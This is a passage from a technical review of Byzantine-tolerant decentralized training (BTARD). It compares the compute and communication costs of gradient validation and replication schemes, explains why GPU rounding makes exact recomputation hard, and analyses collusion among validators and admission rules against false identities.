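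*SENTINEL* (2026) has since tested a defence on language models with 250 million and 600 million weights. Each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine, and the defence checks these intermediate results. In one set of tests, half the machines at each stage were attackers, and a randomly chosen attacker carried out a random attack at a random step. Such attacks are less predictable than the scripted ones used to test BTARD. But *SENTINEL* treats BTARD as a complementary defence for a different part of training, so its results do not show how well BTARD's checks would work on models of this size.

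## What checking costs in compute and time

In the image test, BTARD needed two validators at each step to recover from every attack. A validator computes no gradient of its own, so these checks take up an eighth of the group's training capacity. The protocol also requires more messages, repeated passes of CenteredClip and an occasional accusation, but these add much less overhead. Some earlier defences had several workers compute each gradient. This can take many times as much work, but it keeps false gradients out of the model altogether.

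### The work lost to validators

With m validators among n peers, n − m peers compute gradients, so the share of the group's computing power left for training is

$$\frac{n-m}{n}$$

With two validators among 16 peers, 87.5% of the peers compute new gradients at each step. The share is 93.75% with one validator among 16 peers or four among 64. Steps don't take longer, because validators recompute old gradients while the other peers compute new ones, but each update averages fewer gradients. In the image test, two validators reduced the batch from 128 images to 112, so the group would need about 14% more steps to process the same number of images.

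Gorbunov and colleagues say validation takes up no more than an eighth of the total computation. That is true for the full group of 16 peers, which draws two validators per step. If the peers have banned all seven attackers and still draw two validators, only seven of the nine remaining peers compute gradients, and checking takes up 22% of the work. Dropping to one validator would reduce that share to 11%, and each peer would still be checked almost as often as in the full group. The peers can't safely stop checking, because they don't know whether any attackers remain.

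Each accusation also makes the whole group wait for a verdict, but seven attackers can cause at most seven of these delays. The 16 peers would recompute at most 7 × 16 = 112 gradients in total, whereas two validators would perform 50,000 routine checks over 25,000 steps.

### Messages and hashes

BTARD peers exchange gradients as in ordinary Butterfly All-Reduce, but they also broadcast hashes, distances, inner products and votes. Each peer broadcasts these for every slice, so the number of values each peer receives grows as n², where n is the number of peers. Model size doesn't affect this extra traffic, because a hash has the same length for any slice.

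If a hash takes 32 bytes and a number takes 4, each of 16 peers receives about 10 kilobytes of extra data for checking per step. Exchanging the gradients of ALBERT-large, which has 18 million weights, takes about 135 megabytes in each direction. With 1,000 peers, the extra data would grow to about 40 megabytes, more than a quarter of the gradient traffic. For a model with a billion weights, those 40 megabytes would add only about 0.5% to the gradient traffic. The extra data matters mainly when a very large group trains a small model.

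These estimates count each broadcast value once, but peers also relay each other's messages. Gorbunov and colleagues use the GossipSub protocol, in which each peer relays a message to a fixed number of neighbours, so the traffic is larger than estimated by a constant factor. If every peer relayed every message to all the others, the traffic would grow as n³.

The shared random draw adds only three short values per peer. Turning its result into a random direction for ALBERT-large took 30 milliseconds on the graphics cards used in the test.

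Hashing the gradients takes longer for larger models. Gorbunov and colleagues don't report how long it took, but Arun and colleagues timed a similar task for Verde. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, they hashed the weights and optimizer state in about 2.5 seconds for a model with 1 billion weights and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. A gradient is about a third of that size, so hashing it should take a little under one second for the smaller model and about five seconds for the larger. Computing the gradient also takes longer for larger models, so hashing should remain a small part of each step.

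### The time CenteredClip takes

Gorbunov and colleagues timed CenteredClip's repeated passes for ALBERT-large on an eight-core processor and on a graphics card.

| Passes | Processor, seconds | Graphics card, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

Without an active attack, the rule converged in 2 to 3 passes with τ = 0.25 and in 5 to 10 with τ = 0.125. It needed two to three times as many during attacks. A full training step took 28.56 seconds on average. Ten passes on the processor took about 2% of that time, and twenty took about 3%.

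The paper also breaks down the 28.56-second step, but its figures don't match the table. It gives 23.96 seconds for communication and 4.60 seconds for aggregation with CenteredClip, which is nearly five times the longest time in the table. The two figures add up to the whole step, leaving no time for computing gradients, although each machine had to process 256 text sequences. Sending 135 megabytes should also take well under a second at the machines' network bandwidth of 1 GiB per second. Most of the 23.96 seconds was probably spent computing gradients, and the 4.60 seconds may cover the whole exchange of slices, so the table is the better guide to how long CenteredClip takes.

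The time each peer spends on CenteredClip doesn't depend on the size of the group, because in a larger group each peer averages more slices, but each slice is shorter. The rest of the step may get faster, though. If 256 machines shared the same batch, each would process 16 sequences instead of 256. If computing a gradient takes most of the 23.96 seconds, it would then take about 1.5 seconds, and ten passes on the processor would add 0.6 seconds, a substantial increase. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest running CenteredClip on the graphics card, which is otherwise idle while it waits for the average.

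### Computing every gradient several times

Replication schemes have several workers compute the same gradient and compare the results. Their cost depends on f, the number of attackers they are designed to tolerate.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a trusted server that tolerates up to f dishonest workers by assigning each gradient to 2f + 1 workers and accepting the majority result. With only 2f workers, f attackers could report the same false gradient while f honest workers reported the true one, and the server couldn't tell which was right. One more worker guarantees an honest majority. Chen and colleagues proved that if the server computes no gradients itself, no scheme can recover the exact gradient with fewer copies, however the workers encode their results.

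To tolerate f attackers, DRACO has 2f + 1 workers compute each gradient, so it uses only 1/(2f + 1) of the gradients they compute. Tolerating seven attackers requires 15 copies of each gradient. With 15 workers, every worker would have to process the entire batch, so the group would compute gradients no faster than a single machine.

In return, the final model is identical to one trained without attackers. The attackers can change from step to step, which BTARD's threat model does not allow. Chen and colleagues picked new attackers at random at every step in their experiments.

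Replication may slow a run by a much smaller factor than the number of copies. Chen and colleagues trained a large image network, ResNet-152, on 45 workers with five attackers per step. With replication, computing the gradients took 20.8 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 seconds in ordinary training. But sending them took even longer, so the full step took 68 seconds instead of 30, or 2.3 times as long. With the geometric median and no replication, a step took 254 seconds, most of which the server spent computing the median. Replication therefore slows training less when slow connections leave the workers' processors idle.

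A server can use about half as many copies of each gradient if it only looks for errors at first. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, proposed giving each example to f + 1 workers, where at most f workers are dishonest. At least one of the f + 1 is honest, so if all the results agree, they are correct. If they differ, the server gives the disputed example to f more workers, accepts the majority result, and removes the workers that were wrong. It can remove at most f workers, so over a long run it uses about 1/(f + 1) of the gradients the workers compute.

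With seven attackers, this scheme needs eight copies of each gradient, so only an eighth of its work goes to training. BTARD with two validators spends an eighth of its work on checking and has seven eighths left for training. Removing an attacker reduces the number of copies needed by one, but attackers who never cheat stay in the run and keep that number high.

The server can do without the f extra workers if it computes a few gradients itself. Suppose two workers report the sum of the same four gradients as 10 and 2. The server asks both for the sum of the first two, and both answer 3. They must disagree about the last two, so the server asks for the third gradient, and both again answer 3. Their answers now imply that the fourth gradient is 4 according to one worker and −4 according to the other. The server computes that gradient itself and finds out who lied.

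*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny et al., 2023) shows that f + 1 copies of each gradient are enough to handle f attackers if the server computes up to f gradients itself. In an example with ten attackers, the server computes at most 10 gradients per step, while each worker computes 10,000. The workers also send 48% less data in total than in DRACO. The server can compute fewer gradients if more workers compute each one. With seven attackers, it computes up to seven gradients with eight copies, up to three with nine copies, and at most one with 11.

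That method requires the server to divide the workers into groups, with all the workers in a group processing the same data. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any arrangement that gives each example to the same number of workers.

None of these schemes can use fewer than f + 1 copies of each gradient. If only f workers compute a gradient, they may all be attackers, and the server can't recover the true value unless it computes that gradient itself. A scheme that uses less compute has to let some false gradients through.

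### Using three or five copies

*DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines redundant computation with robust averaging. A trusted server randomly divides the workers into groups of three, and all three compute the same gradients. The server takes the majority result from each group, then combines these results with a rule such as the median. Attackers control a group's result only if the group contains at least two of them. With five attackers placed at random among 45 workers (11%), this happens in about 3% of groups. Under the ALIE attack, DETOX raised the accuracy of a median-based defence on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 86.2%, but the workers had to compute three times as many gradients.

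DETOX relies on attackers being spread randomly across its groups. Attackers who know the groups and can choose which workers to corrupt need only two workers to control a group of three. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) distributes copies of the work so that any two workers share little of it. In one arrangement, 15 workers process 25 parts of a batch, with three copies of each part, and no two workers share more than one part. Two attackers can then falsify at most one part, or 4% of the batch, compared with 20% if the workers were in fixed groups of three.

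The advantage disappears as attackers approach half the group. Seven attackers among 15 workers can falsify at most 56% of the batch in ByzShield and 60% with fixed groups. Without copies, they would falsify only their own 47%, so three copies make the worst case slightly worse when there are nearly as many attackers as in the main BTARD test.

### Checking everyone at random steps

Gupta and Vaidya also proposed a randomized version of their scheme that needs less computation. In most steps, only one worker computes each gradient. With probability q, the trusted server checks all the workers' gradients before updating the model, using the procedure described above, first with f + 1 copies of each gradient and then, if the copies differ, with up to 2f + 1. A worker that keeps cheating is therefore almost certain to be caught eventually, even if q is small.

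They measure efficiency as the share of computed gradients that the master uses in the update. This share is 1 at a step without a check and at least 1/(2f + 1) at a step with one, so the expected efficiency is at least

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\frac{1}{2f+1} = 1 - \frac{2fq}{2f+1}$$

For seven attackers and q = 0.1, the efficiency bound is 90.7%. The formula gives every step equal weight in the average, although a step with a check can take 15 times as much work as one without. Checking can therefore take more than a tenth of the total work.

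Suppose that 16 workers compute one gradient each per step, and the master checks 10 steps out of 100. The 90 unchecked steps take 1,440 gradients, and the ten checked steps take up to 2,400. The total is 3,840, of which the master uses 1,600, or 42%. In general, for every gradient used, the workers compute up to

$$1 + 2fq$$

gradients on average. If no errors appear, the checks stop at f + 1 copies and the average is 1 + fq. The second formula is more realistic for a long run, because each attacker can cause the extra copies only once before the master removes it.

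BTARD with two validators computes 16 gradients for every 14 it uses, or 1.14 per gradient used. With seven attackers and the same amount of work, the master can use a q of only about 0.01, or 0.02 if no errors appear. q is also the chance of catching any given false gradient. BTARD's two validators catch it with probability 0.075, nearly four times the higher q.

BTARD checks gradients more efficiently than the master does because a single validator recomputes the gradient once, with a 60% chance that the validator is honest. The master needs at least seven extra copies to ensure that an honest worker computes one of them. BTARD requires that much certainty only after an accusation, when everyone recomputes the gradient.

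A full check exposes every worker that cheated at that step. If all seven attackers cheat at every step and q is 0.02, the master catches them all at its first check, after about 49 steps on average. BTARD is still faster, as its two validators should need about 18 steps to ban all seven.

Gupta and Vaidya mention that the master could also recompute gradients itself. If it recomputed two of 16 workers' gradients at each step, it would catch a false one with probability 0.125, compared with 0.075 for BTARD's two validators. The master's probability is higher because it is trusted, whereas a dishonest validator could approve an accomplice's false gradient.

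### Adjusting the number of checks

A fixed q may be too low early in training, when the model still has a lot to learn, and unnecessarily high later. Gupta and Vaidya therefore let the master choose a new q at each step by weighing the cost of checks against the risk of a false update. The weight λ given to the risk depends on the model's current average error, or loss, ℓ:

$$\lambda = 1 - e^{-\ell}$$

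The master minimizes a weighted sum of two squares, one for the loss of efficiency and one for the probability of a false update. If c is the probability that at least one attacker cheats at a given step, the solution is

$$q = \frac{\lambda c^2}{\lambda c^2 + (1-\lambda)\left(\frac{2f}{2f+1}\right)^2}$$

Suppose there are seven attackers and at least one always cheats, so c = 1. An untrained network that sorts images into ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, which gives q = 0.91. When the loss has fallen to 0.1, q is 0.11, and the workers still compute up to 2.5 gradients for each one used. The amount of computation comes close to that of BTARD only when the loss has fallen to about 0.01.

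The rule suits language models poorly because their loss usually levels off well above zero. At a loss of 2, the master would check 88% of the steps, and the workers would compute up to 13 gradients for each one used. This is partly because the efficiency term uses the per-step average, which understates how much computation the checks take. The master also has to use a guess for c, because how often the attackers cheat is unknown. Gupta and Vaidya analysed the scheme mathematically but did not test it in training.

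They also suggest checking unusual gradients more often, as well as gradients from workers with a poor record. This should catch crude attacks such as sign flipping sooner, but it would help less against a subtle attack such as ALIE.

### Repeating a whole run or proving it

Verde at least doubles the work because it requires at least two full training runs, and its specially written operators slow training further. Arun and colleagues still put the total at less than ten times what an ordinary run requires. To tolerate seven dishonest trainers that agree on a false result, the client would have to pay for eight runs. Replicating single gradients likewise takes f + 1 copies to tolerate f dishonest workers.

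A cryptographic proof makes the second run unnecessary. The trainer produces a short proof that it ran the program correctly, which the client can check quickly. In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a network with 125 million weights, they cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step. This overhead doesn't depend on the number of attackers, but it limits the method to small and very valuable tasks.

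The table compares the methods by the number of gradient computations, leaving out messages, averaging and the slowdown from special operators. Where that number depends on how many attackers there are, the count is for seven.

| Scheme | Gradients computed for each one used | Do false gradients enter the model? | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD, two validators among 16 peers | 1.14 | Yes, until the peers ban the attackers | No single party, but most peers must be honest |
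| SGDA-CC, one checker among 16 workers | 1.07, plus any repeated steps | Yes, until the server removes the attackers | A server |
| Random full checks by Gupta and Vaidya | Up to 1.14 with q = 0.01, or 2.4 with q = 0.1 | Yes, at steps without a check | A server, and most workers must be honest |
| DETOX and ByzShield | 3 or 5 in the tests | Yes, where attackers outvote honest workers | A server; DETOX also needs attackers to be spread at random |
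| Error detection with f + 1 copies | 8, and up to 15 after an error | No | A server, and most workers must be honest |
| Error detection by Hofmeister and colleagues | 8, plus up to 7 single-example gradients on the server | No | A server that can compute a few gradients |
| DRACO | 15 | No | A server, and most workers must be honest |
| Verde | At least 2, or 8 to tolerate seven dishonest trainers | No, if one trainer is honest | A neutral referee and one trainer |
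| Cryptographic proof | At least 10,000 times the work | No | Nobody who does the training |

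## What exact recomputation requires of data and hardware

BTARD validators compare hashes, and changing a single bit of a gradient changes its hash completely. They therefore can't distinguish a false gradient from an honest one that another machine rounded differently in the last digit. Suppose peers 3 and 8 are both honest but have different graphics cards (GPUs), and peer 3 accuses peer 8 because the hashes differ. When the other peers recompute the gradient, those whose GPUs produce peer 8's hash ban peer 3 and the rest ban peer 8, so a rounding difference splits the group.

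### What has to match

To reproduce a gradient bit for bit, a validator needs everything in this table to match.

| What must match | How honest peers can end up with different values |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Their machines rounded an earlier update differently |
| Training examples and their order | The software distributes examples according to the number of machines |
| Random choices during training | Different GPUs draw different numbers from the same seed |
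| Software | Different versions use different routines for the same operation |
| Order of arithmetic | GPUs divide long sums in different ways |
| Rounding rules | Some machines round a multiplication and the following addition once, others twice |

BTARD's public seed determines the training examples, and all peers receive the same average. But each peer applies that average to its own copy of the weights. If two peers' GPUs round this update differently, their copies diverge, and later checks between the two peers fail.

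### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in the 16-bit format common in machine learning:

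$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

The second result is 0 because the format has no −65,503, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504.

Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in a matrix product is a long sum. A GPU splits such a sum among many parallel threads, then combines their partial sums. GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so fast software splits the sums differently on each GPU model. Some routines combine the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, so even the same GPU can give different results when it repeats a calculation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a remedy in which the split depends only on the length of the sum and the partial sums always combine in the same order.

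In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with identical software, seeds and deterministic settings. The resulting weights still differed by an average distance of 1.1. Changing the order of the training examples had a much larger effect, producing a distance of 133. But even a tiny difference gives the weights a different hash.

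Random numbers caused a separate problem. Given the same seed, five GPU types produced identical numbers when the software requested up to 40,960 at once, but one type produced different numbers when it requested 40,961.

### Why the training data must be public

A validator also needs the target's training examples. Hospitals that train a model on their own patients' records could not show those records to a randomly chosen stranger. Even if they could, an attacker might invent records and compute the correct gradient on them, and a validator who recomputed it would find no error.

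Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by He and colleagues that training cannot be made arbitrarily accurate when attackers are present and the honest peers' data differ. The error is at least on the order of δζ², where δ is the attackers' share and ζ² is the average squared distance between each peer's true gradient and the average of those gradients.

A small example shows where the bound comes from. Suppose 12 of 16 peers send a gradient of 0 at every step and the other four send 2. If everyone is honest, the correct average is 0.5. If the four are attackers with invented data, it is 0. The messages are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer in both, and in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.25. In general, the squared error in the worse case is at least

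$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

With δ = 1/4 and ζ² = 0.75, this gives 0.0625, or 0.25². Recording past gradients doesn't help, because an honest peer with unusual data also sends unusual gradients at every step. If all peers draw from the same public dataset, ζ is zero and the bound disappears. BTARD therefore suits public collections of text or images, but not private records.

### Fixing the order of operations

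Verde's specially written operators come from RepOps, a software library that Arun and colleagues designed to give identical results on different GPUs. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes many entries of the result in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another in a fixed order. This leaves some of the GPU's computing units idle, especially when the matrices are small.

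They compared RepOps with the ordinary PyTorch library, using 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

| Task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
| Training the same Llama model | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

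Large matrix multiplications alone took about 35% longer on a T4 and 60–70% longer on an RTX 3090. The paper's introduction gives the extra time as below 30%, so the times for whole training tasks are a better guide.

In BTARD, every peer would have to use such a library at every step, because any peer might be checked. Even with the lowest overhead in the table, 67%, the group would work at 60% of its normal speed. With two of 16 peers acting as validators, 52% of the group's normal capacity would remain for training. Making the arithmetic match would slow training considerably more than the checks themselves.

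Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs. Anyone can replay any step of the run on one machine, including an Apple computer, and compare the result bit for bit. This required several additions to the library:

- Every machine treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple GPUs do so.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so it doesn't matter which thread draws it.
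- The order of the training examples doesn't depend on how many GPUs take part.
- Machines add up their gradients in a fixed order, which a single computer can imitate.

Reproducible training was 5.2 times slower than training with optimized PyTorch on six machines with eight GPUs each, and 6.8 times slower on one such machine. The reproducible version used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, while PyTorch used 16-bit numbers. When it also used 16-bit numbers, the reproducible version was about 12 times slower on one machine. Hashing the model's state took about 6 seconds of each 28-second step in the full run, because the software first copied the data from the GPUs to the main processor. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of this delay by hashing on the GPUs.

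Reproducibility adds much less overhead when all the GPUs are the same. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of 2% for one training system's deterministic mode, which repeats a run exactly on the same setup. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. Volunteers, however, own many kinds of GPU. A system could let only peers with the same card check each other's work, but an attacker could then choose a card that few honest peers have.

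### Exact sums and imitation on a processor

A fixed summation order may not be enough for low-precision arithmetic, because hardware from different manufacturers rounds intermediate results differently. Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem by preventing any rounding within the sums.

The CertiSum method uses a 4-bit format in which every value is a small whole number times a shared power of two. The products in a sum are therefore whole-number multiples of a common unit. The 32-bit format used for adding them can exactly represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. If the products' absolute values add up to less than that many units, adding the products in any order gives the same exact result. In a training test, 99.2% of the sums met this condition. The software estimates a safe upper limit for each sum and recomputes the sum exactly if it can't confirm that the condition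 holds.

In 200-step runs, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Exact arithmetic added 12–61% to the time per step at larger input sizes, but training was still at least as fast as with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. This overhead is much smaller than that of RepOps, but the GPUs tested were data-centre models with at least 186 GB of memory, which few volunteers own.

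*Hawkeye* leaves the GPU's arithmetic unchanged and imitates it on a CPU. Badash and colleagues ran small test calculations to find the order in which NVIDIA's matrix units add numbers and how they round. Their simulator reproduced, bit for bit, the results of multiplying 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on three generations of GPU. The peer being checked loses no speed, but it has to declare which GPU it used. A CPU would probably be too slow to recompute whole gradients for routine checks, and the method doesn't yet cover every operation in training.

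### Logging the rounding choices

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer and an auditor, who repeats the training to check it, both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each layer to 32 bits. Most of the small differences between different GPUs' results are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

Rounding fails when the exact result lies close to the boundary between two possible values. If the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too, getting 2.

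But the auditor must not copy every rounding choice. If the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor has 1.9999, copying "down" would give 1. The trainer therefore marks a choice to be ignored when its own unrounded result was already close to the rounded value.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They got identical models from every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, but not when they used rounding without the log.

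| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log per step, uncompressed | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step, compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |

These ratios may not include the overhead of 64-bit arithmetic, which the paper lists as a separate limitation. The logs for all 100 passes through ResNet-50's training data would total about 7.5 terabytes. BTARD peers could delete each log after the check, but a target would have to send its validator 96 MB, about the size of the gradient.

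Almost all of this data goes unused. In the ResNet-50 test, the auditor needed to correct only about 25 of the 456 million recorded choices per step. Rounding away a few more digits made corrections unnecessary in both tests, but a result can still fall close to a rounding boundary by chance. Arun and colleagues object that the differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. If it knows the auditor's GPU, it can find the results that lie close to a rounding boundary and choose which way both it and the auditor round them. With 25 such results, it can choose among about 34 million versions of a step. These versions differ very little and all use the correct data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues think a trainer could not use this freedom to plant a backdoor of its choice, but they leave a full analysis to future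 work.

### Accepting small differences

Peers could avoid all this by accepting gradients that differ slightly from their own, but they would then have to decide how much honest peers' gradients can differ. For a 32-bit sum of about 4,000 products, the worst possible rounding error is around 0.02% of the sum of their absolute values. This limit is safe but very loose, because rounding errors usually partly cancel. Yao and colleagues also use a statistical limit, which is about 16 times tighter for a sum of this length and holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

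A third way is to measure real differences. Yao and colleagues ran the same inputs on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and set the limits at three times those values to leave a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst-case limits. Attackers changed the output of the language model BERT-large in up to 59% of attempts under the worst-case limits, but in none under the measured limits.

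Those attacks changed a single output of a finished model. During training, an attacker could add a tiny false shift at every step. Honest rounding differences vary in direction and partly cancel, but the attacker can always push the same way. If the honest differences are independent, deliberate shifts of the same size would move the weights about 158 times as far over 25,000 steps. No validator would object to these shifts, so BTARD's limit on the expected number of false gradients would not apply.

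Such shifts are usually tiny compared with the noise in the gradients, so they are unlikely to ruin the whole model. A targeted change, such as a backdoor, is a more realistic danger. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker who knew the margin and stayed within it while trying to change particular predictions.

They set the margin by repeating honest training on different GPUs and recording how the gradients differed. They compared how the difference was distributed across the gradient's values, rather than only its overall length, because a total can hide a large change in a few values. None of the attacks on language, image-recognition or image-generation models succeeded. The same attack defeated proof-of-learning, an older method that compares distances between model weights, even when the weights were saved after every step.

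This is encouraging evidence, but it doesn't prove that a better attack would fail. The length of training between comparisons also matters. *SciCheck* (2026) compares only short stretches of training, each starting from a recorded state and using a recorded sequence of batches. In *OVIG*, saving the model less often reduces storage but gives differences between honest runs more time to grow, so the margin may have to be wider. Su and colleagues still blocked every attack when they saved the model every 2,000 steps.

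### Why a margin weakens the verdict

An honest gradient can also fall outside the margin. Su and colleagues measured an average false-rejection rate of 0.055% when they reused a margin with other datasets, settings and GPUs. If BTARD's checks had the same rate, two validators per step would reject about 27 honest gradients in 25,000 steps. With only 16 peers, even a few wrongful bans would be serious. The rate would have to be below 0.002% to keep the expected number of wrongful rejections under one.

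An attacker can also submit a gradient at the edge of the margin, so that some honest peers would accept it and others, with different GPUs, would find it too far away. Under ACCUSE, the peers who accept it would ban the accuser, and the rest would ban the attacker. The attacker could therefore deliberately cause the same split that would follow an honest hash mismatch.

If the peers agreed not to ban anyone in close cases, attackers could make borderline accusations without losing a peer, and each accusation would force the whole group to recompute a gradient. Hashes would also no longer be enough, because nearly identical gradients have unrelated hashes. The accused peer would have to send its full gradient to everyone, which is about 72 MB per recipient for ALBERT-large.

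*OVIG*, like the method of Yao and colleagues, relies on a vote by a mostly honest committee. A group that adopted such a vote would lose an advantage of ACCUSE, which doesn't need an honest majority. The group could instead allow a margin of error in routine checks and, when somebody objects, exactly imitate the accused peer's GPU. That would first require *Hawkeye* to cover every operation and every GPU in the run.

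## Collusion, false identities and validators who skip the work

Even if every honest machine can reproduce every gradient exactly, a check protects the model only if the validator carries it out and reports the result truthfully. A validator colluding with the attacker will approve a false gradient on purpose, and one that wants to save effort may approve it without recomputing it. BTARD's design tolerates collusion but assumes that validators don't skip checks to save effort. An attacker who can pose as many peers makes collusion worse, because each false identity is another possible validator.

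### Validators who approve their allies

Gorbunov and colleagues leave false approvals unpunished, so a dishonest validator risks nothing by helping an ally.

With 16 peers, 7 of them attackers, and two validators per step, an honest peer checks attacker A with probability 0.075. Six of the other 15 peers are A's allies, so the chance that one of them checks A instead is

$$\frac{2}{16}\cdot\frac{6}{15} = 0.05$$

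Two in five checks on A are therefore worthless. The next table gives the corresponding chances for other numbers of attackers. Its last column accounts for bans during the process, which make the remaining attackers easier to catch.

| Attackers among 16 peers | Chance that an ally checks A | Chance that an honest peer checks A | False gradients A can expect to send, at most | False gradients from all attackers |
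|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.108 | 9 | 24 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 13 | 62 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 20 | 108 |
| 13 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 40 | 225 |

The cases in the last two rows fall outside BTARD's threat model, which requires an honest majority, but an attacker with enough false identities could create them.

These figures hold only because the shared random draw comes after the commitments. If the attackers knew the assignments in advance, at least five of the seven could cheat at every step without risk, even with no allies among the validators.

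The peers could also punish false approvals later, although BTARD has no such rule. The draws are public, so once an honest validator has exposed A, everyone knows which peers checked A before and approved it. Recomputing those earlier gradients would prove which approvals were false, but the peers would have to keep the weights from earlier steps or be able to rebuild them. An attacker that cheats at every step passes 0.67 checks by allies on average before an honest validator catches it, so three bans would lead to about two more bans.

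### Two validators for each target

Another possible remedy is to assign two validators to each target. The probability that both of A's validators are allies is 6/15 × 5/14 = 0.14, so the chance that at least one is honest rises from 60% with a single validator to 86% with two.

But the second validator could have checked another worker. With two validators per step, pairing them leaves only one target and lowers the chance of catching A from 0.075 to 0.054. With four validators, a quarter of the group, the chance is 0.107 if they work in pairs and 0.15 if they work separately. Pairing does worse because the second validator helps only when the first is dishonest, while a validator with its own target always has a new chance of finding a false gradient.

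Pairs work better against idle validators than against colluders, because an idle validator doesn't know whether its partner will find an error. If A cheats, its pair consists of one ally and one honest peer about half the time. If the two disagreed, one of them would have to be wrong or lying, but the ally can see from the public draw that its partner is honest, so it can save itself by joining the accusation.

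### How newcomers earn trust

So far, the list of peers has been fixed at the start and could only shrink, but volunteers often want to join midway. If anyone could join freely, one attacker could create thousands of signing keys and outnumber the honest peers (a false-identity or Sybil attack). Gorbunov and colleagues propose an admission rule that ties the number of identities an attacker can maintain to its computing power.

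A newcomer starts with an empty public record. At every step it computes a gradient from its own seed and adds a signed hash to the record. The other peers leave its gradients out of the average and use them only for checks. The newcomer can't average slices or act as a validator. It becomes a trusted peer once randomly drawn validators have approved T of its entries. Even after that, a single missing or false hash leads to a ban. When a trusted peer spends a step validating, it adds the hashes it recomputed to its own record, so the record has no gap.

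Each identity has its own seed, so two identities need two different gradients at every step. Suppose an attacker has one machine, just fast enough for one peer, and uses it for identities A and B. It computes A's gradient with probability p, which here no longer means the chance of being caught, and B's gradient otherwise. The neglected identity publishes a random hash. A survives T honest checks with probability pᵀ and B with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so the expected number of trusted identities is

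$$p^T + (1-p)^T$$

Since p is between 0 and 1, pᵀ is at most p and (1 − p)ᵀ is at most 1 − p, so the sum pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ is at most 1. If T is greater than 1, the sum reaches 1 only when the machine always works for the same identity. With T = 10 and an even split, it is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. Even a 90% to 10% split gives only about 0.35.

This calculation counts only checks by honest validators. The peers don't know which validators are honest, so they have to count every approval. If 7 of the 16 trusted peers are attackers, an identity that does half its work passes a check with probability 7/16 + 9/16 × 0.5 = 0.72. The even split then yields about 0.07 trusted identities, which is far worse for the attacker than running one identity properly, but much better than 0.002.

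Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a larger T, long enough for the model to recover from an attack and make progress before a banned attacker can return. They suggest 10% of the training time if almost half the peers may be attackers, and say 1% is enough if the share is about 20%. In a run of 25,000 steps, 10% is 2,500 steps. With two validators among 16 peers, a split identity would then need roughly 310 approvals and would have practically no chance of getting them.

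The drawback is that honest newcomers compute about 2,500 gradients that nobody uses. A volunteer whose connection fails at the wrong moment may have to start again. Volunteers' machines join and leave so often that a rule this strict would waste much honest work.

### Ways around the admission rule

A split machine might still get lucky. If an attacker divides one machine evenly among k identities, the chance that all of them become trusted is

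$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{Tk}$$

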